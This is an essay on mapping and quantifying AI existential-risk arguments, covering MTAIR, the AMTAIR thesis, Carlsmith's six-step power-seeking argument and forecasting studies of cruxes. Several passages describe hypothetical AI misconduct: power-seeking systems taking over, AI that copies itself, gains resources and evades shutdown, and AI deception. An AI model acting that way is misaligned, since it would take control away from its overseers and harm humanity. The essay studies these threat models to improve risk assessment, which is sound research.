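The MTAIR team thought they could not quantify AI risk the way modellers do in many fields, by showing experts a diagram, correcting it, asking for a probability at each node and averaging the answers. Experts on AI risk disagree about the diagram and often about the words in it. A person who rejects the concept of HLMI cannot usefully say when it will arrive. If researchers mean different things by "mesa-optimiser", they are answering different questions when they estimate the probability that one will emerge. People who have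 never worried about mesa-optimisation may not be able to answer at all, so the average would mostly reflect the views of those who already worry about it.

The team therefore wanted to understand the disagreements first. David Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble adapted pile sorting, a technique from sociology and anthropology. An expert groups cards labelled with AI safety terms in whatever way seems useful, while talking through the reasons. The expert can add missing terms and copy a card that belongs in two groups. The interviewer asks why certain terms go together and whether other people would agree. One expert might put "corrigibility" beside "human oversight" while another puts it beside "goal-directedness". The interviewer would then learn that they picture the problem differently before either had given a number.

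This produces conversations and arrangements of cards rather than probabilities for the map's nodes. The team had found no way to summarise them except through lengthy discussion. It had also not decided whether specialists should supply the eventual numbers, since generalist forecasters may predict better even when specialists have the better concepts. As of 2021, the team had tried its methods only internally.

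Some doubts apply to more than one node. Long-range forecasting may be unreliable, the structure of the map may be wrong, and the modellers may have chosen the wrong historical comparisons or overlooked something important. The team called these "meta-uncertainties" and planned to include them in the model, so that a user who distrusts long-range forecasts would get a less confident result.

### A smaller public model of Carlsmith's argument

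A team member told a reader who asked about the full model that it was available privately. The team's 2022 summary, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, describes the software as an initial implementation that can take in probability estimates. The model that the project made public in 2023, with *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, is much smaller than the full one. It has about 150 objects and covers only Joseph Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Its expert estimates came from reviewers whom the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had asked to assess Carlsmith's report.

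Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with advanced capabilities that can plan and that understand their strategic position. It has six steps, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

1. Building such systems becomes feasible, by 2070 in the usual version.
2. Developers have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that do not seek power in harmful ways are much harder to build than superficially useful ones that do.
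4. Developers deploy some of the harmful systems, which cause very large damage.
5. People fail to stop them, and they take over.
6. The takeover destroys or severely limits humanity's potential.

Carlsmith's own probabilities multiply to about 5%. The median for the reviewers was 9.15%, with very large differences between them.

To represent these differences, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* replaces each single probability with a spread of possible ones. Counterintuitively, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75% as the spread around Carlsmith's numbers grew. A forum writer had already argued from a similar calculation that the risk was lower than people thought.

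The drop affects only the median risk, as an example with two steps shows. If both steps have a probability of 50%, the risk is 25%. Now suppose each probability is independently equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is still 25%, and the mean is what matters for a decision. If survival instead required several successes in a row, more uncertainty would raise the median risk.

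The calculation assumes that the answers to different steps are unrelated, which the team doubted. If the two probabilities in the two-step example are always high or low together, the only possible products are 1% and 81%, and the mean rises to 41%. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard may well also expect people to fail at stopping a takeover, so the public model could understate the risk.

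Users can also weigh Carlsmith's argument against broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom or the fate of animals that met a more intelligent species. Participants in a workshop on the model wanted to give these considerations as much weight as the argument, more than the default setting allowed. They also found that the argument's fourth step, which uses a threshold of a trillion dollars in damage, did not fit a quiet takeover by manipulation and economic pressure.

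### AMTAIR and automatic extraction

Meyer (2025), in a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth titled *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tried to automate this kind of work with AMTAIR, a system that uses language models. According to the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, formalising an argument by hand takes 200 to 400 expert-hours. Meyer also writes there that MTAIR gathered probabilities through structured expert interviews, although in 2021 the team had reported only internal tests.

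The process has two stages. A language model first reads a text and lists its claims in a notation that people can also read, with each claim above the claims that influence it. A person can check this structure before any probabilities are added. Software then turns the list into questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is if AI systems seek power and how likely it is if they do not. A language model looks for the answers in the text, and the software builds a Bayesian network (also called a belief network), the kind of model one reader had tried to make from Cottier and Shah's diagram.

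The second stage is harder because writers seldom give numbers. In a practice example in the chapter *AMTAIR*, the text says that people usually do not run a sprinkler when it rains, and the system converts this to a 1% chance that the sprinkler is on when it rains. Another reader might have said 10% or 20%. Where the text gives no guidance, the system assumes as little as possible, which means 50% for a lone yes-or-no claim. Meyer calls such values conservative, but 50% is a high estimate for an unlikely disaster.

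Carlsmith's report was the main test, and a fairly easy one because Carlsmith states the steps and probabilities openly. Meyer reports that AMTAIR recovered the main chain from capabilities through deployment to catastrophe in minutes, and that its probabilities fell within the range of human interpretations. Meyer gives no accuracy score for this test alone. The general figures are in an appendix, *The Validation Frontier*:

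| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AMTAIR's F1 score for structure, on well-structured arguments | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Loss of performance on informal blog posts | About 20% |
| AMTAIR's probabilities within 0.15 of expert estimates | 70% of cases |
| Two human readers' overlap on the main causal relationships | About 85% |
| Correlation between the two readers' probabilities | About 0.6 |

An F1 score is high only when a system finds most of the right items and adds few wrong ones. These results are hard to rely on because the human comparison involved only two people, and elsewhere in the thesis Meyer leaves comprehensive validation to future work. Meyer also treats a structural accuracy of 70 to 80% as the level at which the system would become useful, not as a measured result.

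Even if the figures are right, an error of 0.15 is large in a chain of six steps. If every step has a probability of 0.6, the final risk is about 5%. With 0.75 at every step it is 18%, and with 0.45 it is less than 1%. Errors in both directions would partly cancel, but a language model that assigns too high a probability to "likely" will probably do so throughout. In a much smaller slip, Meyer's own summary of Carlsmith gives the product of the six probabilities it lists as 5%, when it is about 6.4%.

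AMTAIR also misses reasoning that a writer leaves unstated. In the *Discussion* chapter, Meyer answers that the realistic alternative is usually no formal model at all, and that the system's failures often reveal real ambiguities in a text. This is a good argument for using AMTAIR to produce first drafts of maps, but weaker support for the thesis's policy estimates. In one of these, safety certification reduces the risk from about 5% to 1.2%, but only because Meyer assumes that certification is 80 to 90% effective at preventing the deployment of misaligned systems.

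### Whether to ask about the parts or the whole

Engineers have long estimated the risk of reactor accidents by breaking them into smaller events, and some researchers now do the same for particular AI systems. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces paths from a system's capabilities to possible harms. It rates likelihood and severity in broad bands because there is too little failure data for exact figures. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a 2026 forum post, presents nine models of cyber attacks that use AI.

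In the discussion of that post, a critic doubted that breaking the problem into smaller questions improves the estimate. The experts behind the models had judged how likely a given attacker, using an AI model of a given ability, was to complete a given step against a given target. The critic guessed that they would do better by learning everything known about the AI model and then estimating the yearly damage directly. An expert estimating the total can account for criminals rushing to adopt a profitable attack and for victims spending more on defence as their losses grow. Multiplying separate estimates leaves out both effects.

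The modellers replied that experts in their workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. They cited some older studies in which detailed questions produced better judgements, but conceded that the gain might disappear when a model combines the answers. They also wanted to know which factors cause the risk so they could decide what to fix, and a single total cannot show that. They were themselves using a more qualitative approach for loss of control, the subject closest to MTAIR's.

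The critic did not accept that easy agreement was an advantage. If experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. A model chosen by the organisers would then hide that disagreement.

Finding cruxes requires some decomposition, because two overall estimates of 5% and 50% show that people disagree but not where. But the critic's worry had already come true in the public model of Carlsmith's argument. A few of Open Philanthropy's reviewers were reluctant to accept the six steps, and the results table has blanks where their estimates would be. The model's sliders let a user change the numbers but not the structure, which was what these reviewers disagreed with.

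## Whether the maps have helped people find their cruxes

A map helps two people find a crux if they agree that one of its boxes fairly states their disagreement, if a new answer to it would change their conclusion, and if they had not already noticed the point themselves. For example, two swimmers who already know they disagree about crocodiles gain nothing from a diagram with a box for crocodiles.

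In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Cottier and Shah expected their diagram to "reduce confusion and encourage further analysis", and a later comment under the post calls it "a starting point and example for future work". The MTAIR team was more ambitious, because it wanted to separate differences of framework from differences of estimate. Two people who put 10% and 60% on the same node differ in their estimates and can look for evidence. If they mean different things by the node, or one of them thinks it should not be on the map, more evidence will not help until they have resolved that. In an ordinary argument about the chance of catastrophe, these two situations look much the same. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on discussions of AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, divides premises more finely, into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Probabilities suit the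 factual and causal premises but are little use in a dispute about definitions, which is why the MTAIR team turned to sorting cards.

People can also use the maps to learn about the debate. Martin and Eth wrote about takeoff partly for people who could not understand why well-informed researchers disagree so much, and one early reader expected MTAIR to grow into something like a wiki for newcomers. But newcomers have no dispute to resolve yet, so the maps could be useful to them without helping anyone find a crux.

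The objections to the maps are mostly practical. Short labels are ambiguous, and a large map takes years of work, during which the debate changes. People's cruxes also vary, so if a map includes everyone's, each reader will find that most of its boxes don't matter to them. Cottier and Shah conceded part of this when they called their diagram "neither comprehensive nor sufficiently nuanced to capture everyone's views".

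### What later writers did with the 2019 diagram

The page for Cottier and Shah's post lists 34 later posts and comments that link to it, only five of them from after 2021. Many are newsletters, literature reviews and comments recommending the diagram to someone else. One entry from March 2020 has a purpose close to the diagram's, because its author wanted exercises for building intuitions about key disagreements in alignment.

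Three of the better-known entries used the diagram, at most, as background, and none was meant to trace a dispute between two people to a box in it. *Crucial questions for longtermists* (2020) lists questions for people who want to improve the long-term future. *AGI Predictions* (2020) collected readers' probabilities on questions about AGI. A poll like this can show where opinions vary, but a person's unusual answer to a question may have no effect on their conclusion. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) links to the diagram, but its calculation uses the steps of Carlsmith's argument.

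Links to the diagram are a poor measure of its use, since two researchers could have used it to settle a question in private. The clearest public attempt to work with it was by the reader who began rebuilding it as a belief network. That reader asked whether anyone else still used the diagram, and nobody in the discussion answered.

### A No that also leads to a fast takeoff

MTAIR's node "ML exhibits easy marginal intelligence improvements" is one of the analogies the team uses to estimate how hard it will be to improve intelligence once HLMI exists. Answering yes should make a fast takeoff more likely, but one reader pointed out that answering no can too.

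Someone who thinks the decisive insight has already happened will expect today's systems to keep improving as developers make them bigger. That person answers Yes and expects a fast takeoff. Someone else may think the insight is still to come and that making today's systems bigger will never be enough. That person answers No, but also expects a fast takeoff once somebody has the insight. The reader leaned towards this second view. One person could therefore persuade the other about the node without either of them changing their mind about takeoff.

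A member of the MTAIR team mostly agreed and said later modules would cover how improvements might occur. They added that progress could be easy because of one big breakthrough, but also because of a "missing gear" as small as an adjusted training setting. The reader still wanted the label to specify whether "ML" meant today's algorithms, the algorithms HLMI will use, or all machine learning.

The team was right that the complete map can represent this reader's view, because a user can answer No here and then say, in the module on discontinuities, that few breakthroughs remain. But the No can still distort the calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user starts at even odds that improvements will be easy, and the classifier halves those odds when the answer is No. The probability falls to 33%, but it should stay at 50% for someone who thinks today's algorithms are no evidence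 about the ones that matter. To keep it there, the user has to know to set the claim's relevance to zero, and rewording the label would have been simpler.

The map was more useful in a second exchange, where having to place a remark on it exposed an inference that people could then dispute. The team had cited Yudkowsky's reaction to GPT-3 writing an app as evidence that improvements come easily. A reader thought Yudkowsky had instead been arguing against Hanson that a fairly simple program can learn many skills, so AGI need not be a vast collection of modules from many separate projects. The team agreed that this was the original claim and supplied the missing step. If HLMI is also a simple system that gains abilities as it learns, its intelligence should be easy to improve.

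### Measuring cruxes

Cottier and Shah and the MTAIR team chose the nodes for their maps by reading the debate and using their judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, tried to measure how much the answer to each question would change people's minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. The two groups disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

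The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions. The organisers turned the most promising into 37 questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Thirty-three were meant to take ten minutes each to forecast, and the other four about an hour each.

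The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall was unrelated to the discussions, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

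Rosenberg and colleagues scored a question highly if its answer was uncertain and would substantially change a person's forecast. They compared each score with that of a perfect question, one that would reveal whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The best question in the set was worth 5.3% of the perfect one for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25% might lower their estimate to about 6% if an event with a 20% chance happened, and raise it to about 30% if it did not. A question about that event would be roughly as good as the best ones were for the concerned group.

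These are the median answers for four of the questions, with the concerned group's figure first in each cell:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% | 20.7% / 0.1% |
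| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |

The question about evaluators, which was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find them, reduced disagreement the most. The estimates of Rosenberg and colleagues' typical pair of participants started 22.7 percentage points apart. The gap would grow to about 30 points if METR found the abilities and shrink to about 19 if it did not. The pair together gave the finding a 22% chance, so the expected gap is between 21 and 22 points. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35% of the disagreement. Most of the reduction comes from the concerned participant becoming less worried if METR finds nothing.

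By contrast, either of the swimmers would change sides if persuaded about the crocodiles. The groups' best questions also differed, as each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. The five researchers in the table include Rohin Shah, who co-authored the 2019 diagram, and Richard Ngo. News that the five had become less worried would cut the concerned group's estimate to 6% and leave the sceptics' unchanged. Argument maps have no natural place for this kind of evidence, although it can be reasonable to trust someone else's judgement on a technical subject.

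Rosenberg and colleagues traced the deeper disagreement to how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The 2019 diagram covers the question about goals at length. But it omits timelines and the care that developers will take, as readers complained, and none of its hypotheses is about how hard it would be to kill everyone. MTAIR covers more of these questions. Both maps have the further problem that the sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, so a sceptic may follow every arrow and still give little weight to the conclusion.

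Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting questions with early answers may have little relevance to a distant risk, while the relevant ones may take decades to resolve. A precisely worded question can also fail to capture the idea behind it. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power and protect themselves, but a question about four peer-reviewed examples of this had no value for the median member of either group. Participants never gave forecasts that assumed several surprising events together, so a whole set of questions might have a large effect even though each had a small one.

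The sample was small, but other projects had similar results. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion in an earlier tournament had hardly changed either side's views. Structured collaborations between opponents do sometimes change minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. In about 34% of the responses, scholars reported a change of belief, in 24% they reported none, and in 41% they said it was complicated.

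The institute also tested something closer to an argument map. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about events that would change their estimates of extinction risk, and arranged the events in small trees. Eight superforecasters then scored the resulting questions. Those whose answers would be known by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The method took more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully written questions, which McCaslin and colleagues thought was too much work for most subjects.

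### Three of the 2019 questions in 2026

Evidence on *ML scales to AGI?* has moved strongly towards Yes. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI is at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

But the hypothesis requires machine learning to reach human level "without fundamental changes in the assumptions or methods", and this may turn out to be ambiguous. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation that Patel hosted, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects weaknesses such as AI's inefficient use of data to disappear soon after AI takes over AI research. If the automated researchers fix these weaknesses by inventing a new kind of learning, today's methods will have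 led to AGI but been replaced along the way, so both Yes and No will be defensible answers. Cottier and Shah's practical question behind the node was whether safety work on current methods would be relevant to the systems that matter most. That question has become easier to answer, because the systems now speeding up AI research are products of machine learning.

*Agentive AGI?* has held up less well because it combines three properties. A yes requires that the first AGI be best modelled as unitary, unbounded and goal-directed. Companies now build AI agents that act for their users, which suggests an incentive to build agents of some kind. But an agent that books flights within its user's permissions is bounded, and could just as well be one of Drexler's services. Patel's guests discussed future AIs that outnumber people, so someone can expect many goal-directed systems and no single unitary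 one. The node needs to be split before evidence from 2026 can support either answer.

The best evidence on *Recursive self improvement?* comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's benchmark analysis put the speed-up at 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the causes are additive, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its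 earlier rate without AI's help.

AI is therefore speeding up AI research, which is the first half of MTAIR's software route to an intelligence explosion. The second half, which is still unsettled, requires research to keep getting faster. At a constant doubled speed, ten years of progress would just take five, and an average over one year cannot show whether the speed will keep rising. The evidence also doesn't fit neatly into Cottier and Shah's version of the question, which contrasts one system that improves itself with automation spread across the research world. A company whose researchers work alongside many copies of its models is somewhere in between.

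Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help competitors, and METR says much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A map can help people find the right question here, but most of them will not be able to see the evidence needed to answer it.

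In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economist Noah Smith doubts that whether an explosion will happen is the right question for AI safety. His doubt is compatible with MTAIR, since several of the failure modes it maps do not require an explosion.

### The November 2026 debate

In Patel's conversation, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel says they mainly disagree about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. Erdil traces the difference to the "software-only singularity", in which AI systems use a fixed supply of computing power ever more efficiently to do AI research, and the feedback continues through many orders of magnitude.

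This is almost exactly MTAIR's software route, so the team had included the relevant node five years earlier. The map also separates two questions that the single probability combines: when AI will automate AI research, and whether an explosion will follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kokotajlo gives 90% to automation in time and 60% to an explosion after it, which makes 54% overall. Erdil could reach 18% by giving automation only 30% and agreeing about the rest, or by agreeing about automation and giving the explosion 20%. Erdil's doubt is about the feedback loop, which suggests the second. The conditions on the software route then suggest follow-up questions, such as whether a fixed supply of computing power will delay experiments however clever the researchers are.

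Still, Erdil named the crux in the first answer of the conversation. They did not need the map to find it, though the map could have helped them divide it further. The crux also matters less to their conclusions than one would expect from the numbers. Patel had expected a debate but found much more agreement. Both thought that even a 20% chance was serious enough for civilisation to need a workable plan, although Erdil considered it too early for a pause.

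Another crux Patel identifies is how well future AIs will treat people, and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. This fits under MTAIR's treatment of deception. Two people can agree that today's systems behave well but disagree about what that implies for stronger ones, much as they can agree about human evolution but not about its relevance to machines.

The speakers also discussed whether misalignment would slow recursive self-improvement, for instance because researchers cannot rely on AI systems that pursue other goals. MTAIR's arrows run the other way, from the speed of takeoff to the chance of correcting a misaligned system. Adding an arrow from misalignment to takeoff speed would create a loop, which the map's software does not allow.
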